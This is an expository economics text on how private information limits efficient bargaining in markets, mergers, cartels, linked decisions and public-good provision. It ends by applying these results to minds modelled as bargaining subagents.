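The possibility of meeting someone else limits a trader's bargaining power, as rivals do in an auction. Suppose the usual price is about $50 and a trader has a 2.5% chance of having to drop out before the next round. A buyer with a value of $90 expects to gain about $40 if it waits, so waiting costs it about 2.5% of $40, or $1, and it will pay no more than about $51 now. By the same calculation, a seller with a value of $20 will accept no less than about $49.25. The buyer and seller could gain $70 by trading, but they are bargaining over less than $2, so neither can gain much by hiding its value. If the rounds were half as long, they would be bargaining over less than $1.

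Shortening the rounds thus reduces the loss, as raising m does, but cannot reduce it as quickly. Some sellers meet no buyer in a given round, and a share of them proportional to the round's length drop out before the next. These sellers may have had a lot to gain from trading, whereas a double auction loses only trades that are worth very little. Halving the length of a round therefore halves this part of the loss at best, instead of cutting it to a quarter.

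### How people bid in laboratory markets

Equilibrium bidding requires a trader to know the distributions of values and to work out how everyone else will bid. Economists have tested in laboratory markets whether people come close to bidding this way.

Smith (1962), in *Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, ran some of the first market experiments. Each seller had a minimum price and each buyer a maximum, which together determined the supply and demand curves. Each experiment had several trading periods, which lasted five to ten minutes depending on the number of subjects. In the first eight experiments, a subject could trade one unit per period. Subjects could make and accept offers at any time, a format now called the continuous double auction. Prices moved quickly towards the competitive level, and hundreds of later experiments have confirmed this for private values.

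These results are encouraging, but they do not test the theory of shading directly, because subjects who trade repeatedly under the same conditions can learn the price from earlier periods. A trader in the buyer's bid double auction must choose one bid without having seen any price. *Call Market Experiments* (Plott and Pogorelskiy, 2016) has the same limitation. It reports on markets that clear all orders at a single price, with two such calls in each trading day. Subjects could watch the orders arrive before each call, and outcomes approached the competitive equilibrium over time.

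Kagel and Vogt published preliminary experimental results for the buyer's bid double auction in 1993. Cason and Friedman then tested the equilibrium theory under several pricing rules in *Price Formation in Single Call Markets* (1997). They gave subjects new random values and costs in every period so that subjects could not simply learn the price. In some sessions subjects traded with one another, and in others with computer programs that played the equilibrium strategy.

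Cason and Friedman's results supported several of the theory's qualitative predictions, especially when subjects faced the programs. But subjects adjusted their bids to the pricing rule less than the theory predicts. With four traders on each side and uniform values, for example, a buyer should bid 80% of its value if the price comes from the top of the market-clearing range, and its full value if the price comes from the bottom. Subjects' offers also revealed more of their true values and costs than they would in equilibrium, and experienced subjects revealed the most.

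When traders bid more honestly than the theory predicts, the market is more efficient than it predicts. If everyone in a large market shaded their bids and offers half as much as in equilibrium, the efficiency loss would fall to about a quarter of its equilibrium level.

Traders do not need to get their bids exactly right for the market to work well. Suppose that buyers bid 90% of their values however large the market is, while sellers are honest. With uniform values, the price in a large market settles at about 0.474, and buyers need a value of about 0.526 to trade. The loss from missed trades no longer vanishes as traders are added, but it levels off at only 0.28% of the possible gains.

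In the laboratory experiments reported in *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction*, prices converged to the competitive level even when some subjects knew everyone's values and costs. When the experimenters gave traders market power, prices consistently moved away from that level, whether or not the subjects had this information.

### Traders who bid at random

Gode and Sunder showed in 1993 that double auctions can be highly efficient even when every trader is a program that bids at random, as *Trading Institutions in Experimental Asset Markets* recounts. The programs had no strategy or memory and obeyed only minimal constraints, mainly that they could not trade at a loss. Much of the efficiency economists had observed in laboratory markets could therefore come from the trading rules.

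However, these were continuous markets, where a trader whose bid fails can try again moments later. Random bidding does much worse in an auction held only once. Suppose traders' values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, each buyer bids a random amount between 0 and its value, and each seller asks for a random amount between its value and 1. In a large market the price is then 1/2. A buyer with a value of 1 has an even chance of bidding enough to trade, while a buyer with a value of 0.6 has only a one-in-six chance.

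When traders bid at random, every trade is worthwhile, but they realise only 39% of the possible gains. Adding traders does not raise this share, because random bidders do not bid closer to their values when they have more rivals. The 1/m² rate in a single auction therefore depends on traders responding to competition, even if imperfectly. In a continuous market, a buyer with a high value can bid badly several times and still probably make an acceptable bid before trading ends.

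## A few large traders instead of many small ones

Most of the calculations so far give each trader one unit, so the number of traders rises with the number of units. Ownership is often more concentrated. For example, one company may own all the mines in a region, and another may want to buy them. To see the effect of concentration, suppose twelve units are for sale and buyers want twelve, with values uniform between 0 and 1, and only the division of supply and demand among traders changes.

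### Twelve units under different owners

Twelve independent buyers and twelve independent sellers lose about 0.17% of the possible gains under the best unsubsidised mechanism. If one seller instead owns all twelve units and values each at c, and one buyer values each at v, every payoff in the single-pair problem is multiplied by twelve and nothing else changes. The two traders could gain 12 × 1/6 = 2 on average, but they lose 15.6% of that. Fully efficient trade would need a subsidy of 2, compared with 0.24 for the 24 separate traders.

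A single owner on each side can do much better than this if its values differ from unit to unit. Suppose the seller has twelve separate uses for its units, each with an independent value, and the buyer has twelve such uses too. The possible gain is 2.88, the same as for 24 separate traders, but only two people know the 24 values. They could sign a contract for six units at a price of 1/2 each. The seller would hand over the six units it values least, and the buyer would put them to its six best uses. Those uses average 9.5/13 in value to the buyer, and the units average 3.5/13 in value to the seller, so the contract produces a gain of 6 × 6/13, or about 2.77, and loses 3.8% of the possible gain.

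Neither side has a reason to exaggerate, because the contract does not depend on what anyone reports. Fixing the quantity sacrifices little of the gains from trade because about six trades are usually worthwhile. Each side can predict the other's values as a group, but not individually. Either side may refuse to sign if it expects to lose, but this happens less than 1% of the time.

| Owners on each side | Independent private values in the market | Possible gain | Share lost |
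|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve, with one unit each | 24 | 2.88 | 0.17% |
| Six, with one value for two units each | 12 | 2.77 | 0.69% |
| Three, with one value for four units each | 6 | 2.57 | 2.7% |
| One, with one value for all twelve units | 2 | 2.00 | 15.6% |
| One, with a separate value for each unit (fixed contract for six) | 24 | 2.88 | 3.8% |

The last row describes one simple contract, and a better arrangement may exist. Loertscher and Marx (2021) point out in *Incomplete-Information Models for Industrial Organization* that economists do not know the optimal mechanism when several traders each have several pieces of private information.

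### Linking many decisions

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) develops a general method for using this kind of predictability. Its example has a seller who values an item at either 0 or 8 and a buyer who values it at either 2 or 10, with both values equally likely for each. Trade is worthwhile unless the seller's value is 8 and the buyer's is 2. Suppose they trade whenever their reported values make it worthwhile, at a price halfway between those reports. A seller with a value of 0 will then lie, because it expects to gain 4.5 by claiming a value of 8 and only 3 by telling the truth.

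Now suppose that the two bargain over many items at once, with independent values for each. Each side must label exactly half the items "eager" and the rest "reluctant", since those are the proportions the distribution predicts. The seller can still call an item worth 0 to it "reluctant", but only by calling an item worth 8 "eager". It expects to gain 3.5 on these two items if it labels them honestly, but to lose 0.5 if it swaps the labels, mostly because it will often have to sell the item worth 8 for 1 or 5.

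In the general version, each trader reports a value for each of K items, and its reports must match the known distribution of its values. A mediator then applies the desired rule to each item as if the reports were true. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that reporting as honestly as this quota allows is an equilibrium, and that the gains in every equilibrium approach those of the desired rule as K grows. The desired rule must be efficient, because otherwise traders might gain by shuffling their reports among the items.

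Suppose a buyer and a seller bargain over K different paintings, and their values for each are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each trader ranks the paintings from 1 (least valuable) to K (most valuable), and a mediator assigns a painting ranked r the value r/(K + 1), the average for that rank. A painting changes hands if the buyer ranks it higher than the seller does, at a price halfway between the two assigned values. The buyer must use each rank once, so its expected total payment is the same whatever order it chooses. Its ranking affects only which paintings it is likely to get, so it gives the highest ranks to the ones it values most. The seller ranks honestly for the same reason.

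The buyer's rank exceeds the seller's by (K² − 1)/(6K) on average, counting zero when it does not exceed it. The expected gain per painting is therefore

(K² − 1)/(6K) × 1/(K + 1) = (1/6)(1 − 1/K).

The efficient gain is 1/6, so the relative inefficiency is exactly 1/K, which is 8.3% for twelve paintings and 1% for a hundred. With six or fewer, the ranking loses more than the 15.6% lost by bargaining over each painting separately, because a small set of values is too unpredictable.

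The rate is 1/K for the same reason that small misreports in a double auction cause much smaller losses. A painting's true value typically differs from its assigned value by order 1/√K. Such an error changes the decision only if the buyer's and seller's values are close, in which case the loss is small. In Jackson and Sonnenschein's model, each trader has a fixed, finite list of possible values, so a false report can be badly wrong. They estimate a general rate of 1/√K but note that many problems do better. Cohn (*A note on linked bargaining*, 2010) obtains an exponential rate for bargaining by using quotas that differ slightly from the expected proportions.

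### Refusals and mistaken quotas

A quota can force a trader into a bad deal. Jackson and Sonnenschein give the example of a seller who happens to value all 500 items highly and would have to report low values for many of them. They let each trader refuse to trade, but only for all the items together. If traders could withdraw single items, the seller could report a low value for an item and then decline to sell it, so the quota would no longer prevent false reports. With twelve paintings, each side would refuse about 2% of the time, which raises the loss from 8.3% to about 10%.

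Refusals also explain how linking can come so close to efficiency even though exact efficiency still requires a subsidy equal to the entire gain. With twelve paintings, that subsidy is 2, because even a buyer who values every painting at zero must not expect to lose, but such a buyer almost never appears. Suppose the mediator uses VCG payments and charges each side an entry fee of just over 1, which it refunds if the other side refuses. The fees cover the average deficit. Before the fee, a buyer's expected gain averages about 2, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the buyer refuses only about 2% of the time. The total loss is also about 2%, and it falls exponentially as the number of paintings grows.

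A designer who uses quotas needs to know the distribution of values. *Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) calculates how much a mistake about the distribution matters for a doctor who must prescribe three drugs in fixed proportions. With 200 patients and the right quota, at most 10% of patients get the wrong drug on average. If the quota underestimates the need for one drug by one percentage point, fewer than 2% get the wrong drug when there are many patients.

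There can be more wrong decisions than the quota makes unavoidable. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) gives an example in which a trader could satisfy the quota with one false report but prefers to make two, because together they reduce the trader's payoff less. The example required a correction to the original theorem's bound on lies, but the share of false reports still vanishes as K grows.

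People can also link decisions without a mediator. *Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues, 2025) studies negotiators who know the greatest total gain but not which set of goods would produce it. In theory and in laboratory experiments, they can trade efficiently if they can propose deals covering several goods, but every equilibrium is inefficient if they must negotiate each good separately. *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023) also reports that laboratory bargainers often traded the efficient set of issues, but good agreements depended on being able to negotiate bundles.

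### What matters besides the number of traders

The loss therefore depends on the number of traders, the number of independent pieces of private information, and how much each piece moves the terms of trade. A seller with one value for twelve paintings can raise the price of all twelve by exaggerating that value. If it values each painting separately, it can credibly claim that some are worth more to it than others, but not that all are unusually valuable. This limit on exaggeration disappears if the twelve values move together. For example, if the seller's need for cash determines what every painting is worth to it, the seller has in effect only one value.

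Who owns the units at the start also matters. Suppose two people each have one value for all twelve units, but each begins with six. Trade moves six units to whoever values them more, so the possible gain is 6 × 1/3 = 2 on average, the same as when one person begins with all twelve. But neither person knows whether they will buy or sell. Sellers gain by overstating a unit's value and buyers gain by understating it, so the two temptations partly cancel. *Bargaining among partners* (Loertscher and Marx, 2024) shows that fully efficient trade is typically possible for a wide range of ownership shares between the extremes, provided the two have equal bargaining power. The loss can therefore fall from 15.6% to zero without any change in the number of people or values.

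### Withholding units to move the price

A large seller may sell too little even when everyone knows its values. Suppose twelve buyers want one unit each, their values for a unit are $115, $105, $95 and so on down to $5, and the units are worth nothing to their owners. If twelve people own one unit each, all the units sell for $5 or less. An owner who held back their only unit would earn nothing.

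If one seller owns all twelve units and charges everyone the same price, it sells six at $65 and earns $390. Selling a seventh would bring in $55 but lower the price of the other six by $10 each, a loss of $60. The seller therefore keeps six units that are worth something to buyers and nothing to itself, and a quarter of the possible $720 gain is lost.

The seller would like to offer the remaining units at lower prices to only the other six buyers. It can't, because it doesn't know who they are, and buyers with high values would pretend to have low ones. The extra income from selling one more unit, called marginal revenue, is the same as the buyer's virtual value. The cost of leaving information rents to buyers with higher values is the income the seller loses by lowering the price for them.

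Traders with larger holdings have more reason to withhold units. In a large market with m units on each side and uniform values, holding back one unit moves the price by about 1/(2m). A trader with one value for k units benefits from that change on every unit it still trades, so the wedge is about k times as wide as with single-unit traders. The relative inefficiency is then about k²/(4m²), which is the earlier estimate of 1/(4m²) with m replaced by m/k, the number of traders on each side. The loss still vanishes as the market grows if holdings stay the same size, which fits Cripps and Swinkels's result for traders who deal in several units, but not if holdings grow as fast as the market.

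### Mergers between sellers

A merger changes both how many traders compete and how much bargaining power each has. In *Countervailing Power*, a 2019 working paper, Loertscher and Marx separate these effects by giving each side a bargaining weight, which measures how strongly the bargaining process favours that side's gains. They model one buyer who wants a single unit and several sellers who could supply it. If the weights stay the same, a merger between sellers never raises the total gains from trade and sometimes lowers them, but a merger that makes the weights more equal can raise them.

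Their 2021 chapter gives an example with two sellers and a buyer whose value is uniform between 0 and 1. A merged seller can use whichever of the two production costs is lower, and this lower cost is also uniform between 0 and 1. The possible gain is therefore 0.167 both before and after the merger.

Before the merger, the buyer has all the bargaining power and sets the highest price it will pay, and the expected gain is 0.131. If the buyer keeps this power after the merger, the gain falls to 0.125, because the buyer bargains harder with the merged seller and worthwhile trades fail more often. If the merger gives the two sides equal power, they reach the best unsubsidised outcome for a single pair, with a gain of 0.141. For the total gain to rise, the buyer must lose a substantial part of its power, but not so much that the seller holds all of it.

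The buyer loses from the merger if it keeps all its power. A buyer with a value of 1 expects to gain about 0.265 when the two sellers compete and 0.25 after they merge. Before the merger it could play one seller off against the other, and its ability to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer does not fully make up for losing that competition. (The chapter prints 0.41 for the first figure, but its own formula gives 0.265.)

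A merger can also hurt the buyer without reducing total gains. If the buyer uses an auction to buy from the cheapest seller whenever trade is worthwhile, the merged firm supplies the unit exactly when one of its two parts would have. But the buyer pays more when one part would have won and the other part's bid, the second lowest, would have set the price.

### When a buyer and a seller merge

Vertical integration joins a buyer with one of its suppliers. If there is only one buyer and one seller, and their possible values overlap, integration raises total gains because the bargain that might have failed now takes place inside one firm. This assumes that the firm can resolve its internal problems of private information. If its divisions hide their costs from headquarters, the same problem may remain inside the merged firm.

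Integration can lower total gains when an outside supplier remains. Suppose that two suppliers have costs uniform between 0 and 1, and that the buyer always values the input at more than 1. Before integration, an auction always selects the cheaper supplier, at an average production cost of 1/3. After the buyer merges with one supplier, it will pay the other no more than its own cost of making the input. The merged firm and the outside supplier then face the single-pair problem with uniform values. Even under the best mechanism, the outside supplier produces the input only if its cost is lower by at least 1/4, so the average production cost rises to 0.359. Loertscher and Marx note in an article on US merger guidelines that the integrated firm sometimes sources the input internally even though an independent supplier has a lower cost.

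Loertscher and Marx conclude that authorities should not presume that vertical integration raises total gains, because whether it raises or lowers them depends on how well the market worked beforehand. *Make or buy or sell* (Loertscher and Marx, 2023) studies markets that cannot be efficient unless some firms sometimes make the good, sometimes buy it and sometimes sell it. In that model, vertical mergers never rule out efficient trade, and horizontal mergers never make it possible. The paper also finds that two firms typically profit from transferring assets between themselves, even when the transfer reduces total gains, so firms' willingness to merge is weak evidence that the merger benefits the market as a whole.

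### Small traders who act as one

Traders can gain the power of a large owner by colluding. Suppose a large market has m buyers and m sellers with uniform values, and all the sellers form a cartel. Without the cartel, about half of the units would sell at a price near 1/2. To sell a share q of the units, the cartel must lower the price to 1 − q, so its marginal revenue is 1 − 2q. The last unit it sells is worth q to its owner. The cartel gains most when marginal revenue equals that value, so it sells a third of the units at a price of 2/3. The sellers' combined gain rises by a third, but the market loses 11% of the possible gains, however many traders it has. The 1/m² rate therefore requires traders to act independently, which a large number of traders does not guarantee.

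The cartel's members have to stick to their agreement, though. A seller who values its unit at 0.4 is supposed to keep it, but could make a profit of 0.27 by selling at the cartel's price. The members also have to work out which of them have the lowest costs, which is private information. If they meet repeatedly, they can link their decisions. Jackson and Sonnenschein cite Pesendorfer's work on a related mechanism that colluding bidders use to decide who should win each auction in a series.

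A second cartel can partly undo the losses caused by the first. If all the buyers colluded too, and each cartel knew its own members' values, the two could sign a contract to trade half the units. With m units on each side, this loses 1/(2(m + 1)) of the possible gains, which is close to zero in a large market. A cartel of many independent traders is easier to bargain with than a single owner with one value for everything, because its members' values as a group are predictable.

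Collusion can also undermine a quota mechanism with three or more traders. Two buyers might each meet their own quota but coordinate which items they claim to value highly. Jackson and Sonnenschein add a statistical test to prevent this. Since values are independent, any group's reports should occur in the expected proportions among the items to which another trader assigns a particular value. If the proportions differ too much from those expected, the mediator replaces the group's reports with random ones that meet the quotas. As the number of linked decisions grows, the most that any member of a coalition can gain by colluding falls to zero.

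## Shared decisions, where more participants make the loss worse

In a market, one buyer can turn down a trade while everyone else goes on trading. Some decisions can't be divided this way. For example, families who want a shared playground either all get one or all go without. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies yes-or-no decisions that need every member's agreement, when each member privately knows what a yes is worth to them. If these values are independent, under very mild conditions the probability that the group reaches an efficient agreement falls to zero as the group grows.

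The bargain between one buyer and one seller is the two-person version of this problem. Suppose two neighbours have values uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and must share a cost of 1. A neighbour with value 1 − c is in the same position as a seller with cost c, so the mathematics is identical. Dearden (1997), in *Efficiency and exclusion in collective action allocations*, calculates that the neighbours can gain at most 0.141 of a possible 0.167, the same 15.6% loss as before. The loss falls to 0.25% with ten buyers and ten sellers, but rises to more than 95% with ten neighbours and a cost of 5.

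Mailath and Postlewaite give an example in which it is common knowledge that a project is efficient, yet the probability that the group approves it goes to zero as the group grows. A single buyer and seller in this position could trade at a fixed price. The equivalent for a group is to split the cost equally, but everyone will agree to that only if each share is below the lowest value that any member might have.

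### What voluntary contributions can raise

In *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, Neeman (1999) explains why everyone in a large enough group wants to understate their value. A member can report their true value and pay accordingly, or report a lower value and pay less, at the risk that the group then raises too little money. As the group grows, one member's report becomes less likely to decide the outcome, but reporting honestly still costs that member just as much.

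Virtual values, which allow for information rents, show how much money this leaves. Let C be the total cost, n the number of members and ψ(v) the virtual value of a member with value v. Let q be the probability that the project goes ahead, given the reports. Xi and Xie (2021), in *Strength in Numbers*, express a mechanism's expected budget in these terms. It can avoid a deficit only if

E[(ψ(v₁) + … + ψ(vₙ) − C) × q] ≥ 0,

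where E stands for the average over all possible values. In the cases where the project goes ahead, the members' virtual values must on average add up to at least the cost.

Next, we average the virtual value, v − (1 − F(v))/f(v), one term at a time. If v₀ is the lowest possible value, the average of v is v₀ + ∫(1 − F(v)) dv. Averaging the second term means multiplying it by the density f(v) and integrating, which also gives ∫(1 − F(v)) dv. The two integrals cancel, so the average virtual value is v₀.

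If a project went ahead whatever the members reported, each report would affect only that member's own payment. Everyone would then claim the lowest possible value, and the organiser could collect no more than v₀ from each member.

By the law of large numbers, the average virtual value in a large group is almost always close to v₀. If the cost per head is higher than v₀, the virtual values rarely cover it. The organiser can approve the project only when the reports are unusually favourable, but this helps less and less as the group grows. Let σ be the standard deviation of a member's virtual value. Choosing the favourable cases can contribute at most σ/(2√n) per head to the expected budget, so

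probability of a yes ≤ σ / (2√n × (C/n − v₀)).

Xi and Xie prove that this limit falls in proportion to 1/√n if the cost per head stays the same. This improves on Mailath and Postlewaite's limit of order 1/n^(1/4).

### A playground that costs less than it is worth

Suppose that each family's value v for a playground is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and that the playground costs 0.3 per family. The average value is 0.5, so the playground is almost certainly worth building for a large group. But a family's virtual value is 2v − 1, which averages zero. The virtual values cover the cost only if 2v − 1 averages at least 0.3 in the cases where the group builds, which means the families' values must average at least 0.65 in those cases.

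The best voluntary, unsubsidised mechanism approves the playground whenever the families' average value exceeds the lowest cutoff that meets this condition. The table shows how the cutoff changes with the number of families.

| Families | Cutoff for the average value | Playground is worth building | Best mechanism builds it | Share of possible gains lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 70% | 70% | 0% |
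| 2 | 0.47 | 82% | 55% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.57 | 94% | 30% | 48% |
| 10 | 0.61 | 98.7% | 12.5% | 78% |
| 20 | 0.63 | 99.9% | 2.5% | 96% |
| 50 | 0.64 | Almost 100% | 0.03% | 99.95% |

A single family compares its own value with the cost. As the group grows, its average value settles near 0.5, while the cutoff that average must reach rises towards 0.65. If values run from $0 to $1,000, a playground for twenty families costs $6,000 and is worth $10,000 to them on average, but under the best voluntary arrangement they build it only one time in forty. With a hundred families and the same cost per family, they build it less than one time in a million.

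The hundred families could not raise the money even under the rule that collects the most. They would then build only when their average value was above $500, which happens half the time. Each family's report could change the decision in at most about 14% of cases, and expected contributions would total only $2,300, compared with a cost of $30,000. With 10,000 families, expected contributions would rise to about $23,000, but the cost would be $3 million.

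### Claims for pollution damage

Rob (1989), in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, found a similar failure when a firm has to compensate people instead of collecting money from them. The firm wants to build a polluting plant, which any resident can veto. Each resident privately knows how much the pollution would harm them and has a reason to overstate that harm, because a higher claim brings more compensation. As the number of residents grows, the firm can no longer pay all the claims and still make a profit.

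The calculation is like the one for the playground. A resident who accepts pollution is like a seller, and a seller's virtual value is on average equal to the highest possible cost. Suppose that damage is uniformly distributed between $0 and $1,000 per resident and that the plant would earn the firm $700 per resident. The average damage is $500, so the plant is worth building, but getting residents to report their damage honestly would require paying them nearly $1,000 each. A resident who would suffer $400 of damage corresponds to a family that values the playground at $600, so the playground table also gives the highest probability of building the plant under any voluntary, unsubsidised arrangement. A profit-maximising firm builds even less often.

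### How the result depends on the cost and the distribution

A larger group is at a disadvantage only if the total cost grows fast enough with its size. Xi and Xie show that when a participant's lowest possible value for the project is zero, the most a group of n can raise grows in proportion to √n. If the cost grows faster than √n, the probability that the group funds the project goes to zero. If it grows more slowly, a suitable mechanism can make this probability approach one without a deficit in large groups. A lighthouse that costs the same however many ships use it therefore becomes easier to fund as the number of ships increases. Each ship needs to pay only about 1/n of the cost, while its chance of deciding the outcome can fall as slowly as 1/√n.

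A similar failure occurs when a group can choose how much of a good to provide, rather than between only two options. Norman (2002), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions*, proves that if each member's lowest possible value is zero and the cost per head stays the same, the expected quantity goes to zero as the group grows.

Correlated values can help, because the organiser can check each member's report against the others'. Xi and Xie cite a mechanism by Kosenok and Severinov that uses this correlation to achieve efficiency, but the organiser must know the exact joint distribution of the values. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, studies Rob's problem with correlated damages and finds that if transfer payments cannot be negative, the limit on what a mechanism can do is similar to the one for independent values.

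*Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (Kambhampati, 2026) studies a profit-maximising firm that is not assumed to know any distribution. The firm compares mechanisms by their worst possible outcome, then by their second-worst, and so on. In an auction for a private good, this approach leads to an efficient mechanism. For a good that everyone shares, it leads to a mechanism that almost never provides the good in a large group unless nearly everyone values it highly.

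Suppose ten people each value a good at either 1 or 0, and it costs 5. It is worth providing if at least six people want it. By Kambhampati's formula, the firm provides it with probability 8% when seven people want it, 22% when eight do and 50% when nine do. If the firm always provided the good when eight or more people wanted it, and nine did, any one of them could claim a value of 0 and still get the good, so the firm could not charge them anything. With a hundred people and a cost of 50, the probability is at most about 0.1% even when ninety people want the good.

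### Why large markets work better

In a market, a buyer who understates their value may miss out on the good. If the price is about $500, a buyer who values the good at $900 but bids $400 gives up a gain of about $400. But a family that reports $400 instead of $900 for the playground can still use it if the other families pay for it.

The same difference appears in the virtual values. In a large market with values uniform between 0 and 1, the buyers who trade have values above 1/2 and the sellers who trade have values below 1/2. Virtual values average 1/2 in both groups, so efficient trade nearly pays for itself. The average across all buyers is zero, but those with low values don't trade and so aren't counted. Everyone uses the playground, by contrast, so the organiser has to count everyone's virtual value.

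A market with a hundred buyers and a hundred sellers needs a subsidy of 0.25 to achieve its full gain of about 25. A hundred families who build the playground whenever it is worthwhile gain about 20, but they need a subsidy of about 30 because they voluntarily contribute almost nothing. The playground subsidy grows in proportion to the group, whereas the market's total subsidy levels off. This is why the market's relative inefficiency can fall in proportion to 1/m².

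### Excluding people who don't pay

The organiser of a shared project can sometimes keep out people who don't pay, for example by putting a gate on a park or encrypting a television channel. Economists call these excludable public goods. Serving one more user costs nothing, so turning anyone away is wasteful, but the threat of exclusion gives people a reason not to understate how much they value the good.

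Norman shows that in a large group, the best mechanism comes close to charging a fixed fee. If the fees cover the cost of the good, the organiser provides it and admits everyone who pays. Honest reporting is a dominant strategy, and nobody pays more than the good is worth to them. As the group grows, the probability of providing the good approaches one if the best possible fee raises more per head than the good costs, and zero if it raises less.

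With uniform values between 0 and 1, a fee of p raises p(1 − p) per family, which is at most 0.25. A fee therefore cannot pay for the playground that costs 0.3 per family, even though it is worth 0.5 on average. A fee of about 0.28 can pay for a playground that costs 0.2 per family, but the 28% of families who value it below the fee stay out. This loses about 13% of the possible gains, however large the group becomes. Without exclusion, the group would almost never build this playground either.

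A profit-maximising owner would charge 0.5 and keep out half the families, which would lose about 42% of the possible gains. Norman finds that, in a large group, such an owner deciding whether to provide a good nearly always makes the same choice as a welfare-maximising organiser, but charges too much. An owner who can also choose the quantity generally provides too little.

Dearden proposes a cost-sharing rule that requires no knowledge of the distribution. The organiser announces what each person would pay for every possible number of contributors. If a visiting speaker costs $600, for instance, six contributors would pay $100 each and ten would pay $60 each. Everyone states the smallest number of contributors at which they would join, and the largest group whose members all agree to their equal share hears the speaker. Honesty is a dominant strategy, and the payments always equal the cost.

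For two people with uniform values and a total cost of 0.6, this rule produces an average gain of 0.391. The efficient gain is 0.436, and the best mechanism achieves 0.406 with exclusion and 0.386 without it. Dearden's rule becomes fully efficient in the limit if the total cost stays fixed as the group grows, because the equal share shrinks until almost everyone is willing to pay it. If the cost per head stays the same, exclusion generally leaves a loss in groups of any size.

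### Giving up the individual veto

A group can do much better if it binds every member to the outcome, including those who lose by it. *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* (Hellwig, 2021) applies VCG payments to this case, in a form called the Clarke–Groves mechanism. The project goes ahead if the reported values add up to more than the cost, and everyone then pays an equal share. A member whose report changes the decision also pays for the loss this causes the others.

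For example, suppose three families value a playground at 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and it costs 0.9. The values add up to 1.1, so they build it, and each pays 0.3. The second and third families together pay 0.6 for a playground worth 0.3 to them, so they would have preferred not to build. The first family changed the decision and therefore pays an extra 0.3. The group cannot simply hand back this surplus, because the refund could affect what members report.

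Hellwig proves that the probability of any such surplus goes to zero as the group grows and the cost per head stays the same. Suppose the playground costs 0.5 per family, which makes the decision as close as possible. The chance that any family changes the decision is at most about 14% with a hundred families and about 1.4% with 10,000. In nearly all other cases, everyone pays an equal share and the payments exactly cover the cost.

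This result still holds if nobody knows in advance how popular the project is. Hellwig assumes that a common factor affects everyone's value, so the group cannot decide in advance from the average value. In a large group, the reports show whether the average value exceeds the cost per person, and hardly anyone can gain by misreporting.

The mechanism by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet balances payments exactly, but the organiser must know what members believe about one another. Hellwig shows that for groups of more than two, no mechanism that treats members alike can always be efficient, balance its budget exactly and keep reports honest for every distribution of values.

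Members with low values lose when the group gives up the veto. In the group of a hundred families, each pays $300 towards the playground. About thirty of them value it at less than that, and they lose $150 each on average, or $4,500 in total. The other seventy gain about $24,500. They could easily compensate the losers, but if the organiser offered compensation, other families would claim to have low values too.

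Binding everyone also fails to prevent collusion. Hellwig notes that members who coordinate their reports can block an efficient decision even in a large group, although no single member could. For example, the thirty families who expect to lose could all report values of zero. The playground would still go ahead, because the other seventy families value it at about $45,500 in total, but the same collusion could change the result of a closer decision.

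### Changing the starting point

A veto preserves the default outcome, which is what happens if the members fail to agree, so changing the default can also help. Neeman studies a firm that chooses how much to produce and therefore how much to pollute. The residents have reason to overstate the damage if the firm needs their consent for any production, and to understate it if they have to pay the firm to produce less.

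Neeman divides the rights between the firm and the residents. The firm may produce up to a certain level freely, but needs the residents' consent to produce more. The two temptations then counteract each other, as they do for two business partners who don't yet know which of them will buy the other's share. In some cases this makes fully efficient, voluntary agreement possible. In other cases an arbitrator has to force some people to accept the outcome, but Neeman shows that only slight coercion is necessary if the rights are well chosen.

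The right division depends on how profits and damage vary with production and on what people believe about one another. But when an efficient division exists, there is usually a range of them, so legislators do not have to find one exact level or revise it after every small change.

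## What the results imply for an agent made of subagents

Some theories describe a single mind as a group of subagents, each with its own preferences and private information. In a tired student, one subagent might want to sleep while another wants to finish an essay. The mind can act as though it had one consistent set of goals if its subagents bargain efficiently, but bad bargaining may leave it stuck with choices that every subagent would like to change.

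Economists usually model a single agent as an expected utility maximiser, which assigns a number to every outcome and chooses the option with the highest average number. Such an agent has complete preferences, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, in which case the slightest improvement to one would make the agent prefer it. A committee whose members each hold a veto can have incomplete preferences. If one member prefers X and another prefers Y, the committee won't give up X for Y or Y for X, even after a small improvement to either.

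In 2023 John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that the members of such a committee can gain by making contracts with one another. Unless bargaining breaks down, they argued, the members will keep doing so until the committee acts like a single utility maximiser.

### The pizza contract

Suppose two subagents share one pizza every night. The first likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. The second likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with the other two.

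On half the nights, the subagents start with a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy. On the other half, they start with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. The first subagent vetoes the swap to anchovy and the second vetoes the swap to pepperoni, so they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy the other half.

Both would do better if they agreed in advance to accept every swap. They would still eat anchovy half the time, but on the other nights they would eat pepperoni instead of mushroom.

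If one offer is more common than the other, they can turn it down some of the time. Suppose they start with mushroom on 75% of nights and anchovy on 25%. They could accept anchovy on a third of the mushroom nights and always accept pepperoni. They would still eat anchovy on 25% of nights, and pepperoni would replace mushroom on another 25%.

Each contract settles a question on which the committee had no preference. If the members can use lotteries, the committee's choices maximise a weighted sum of their utilities once no further contract could help one member without hurting another. The weights reflect the terms the members agreed on.

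### When private information blocks a contract

One reader replied to Wentworth and Lorell by citing the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. If subagents have private information, they may fail to make contracts that would benefit them all.

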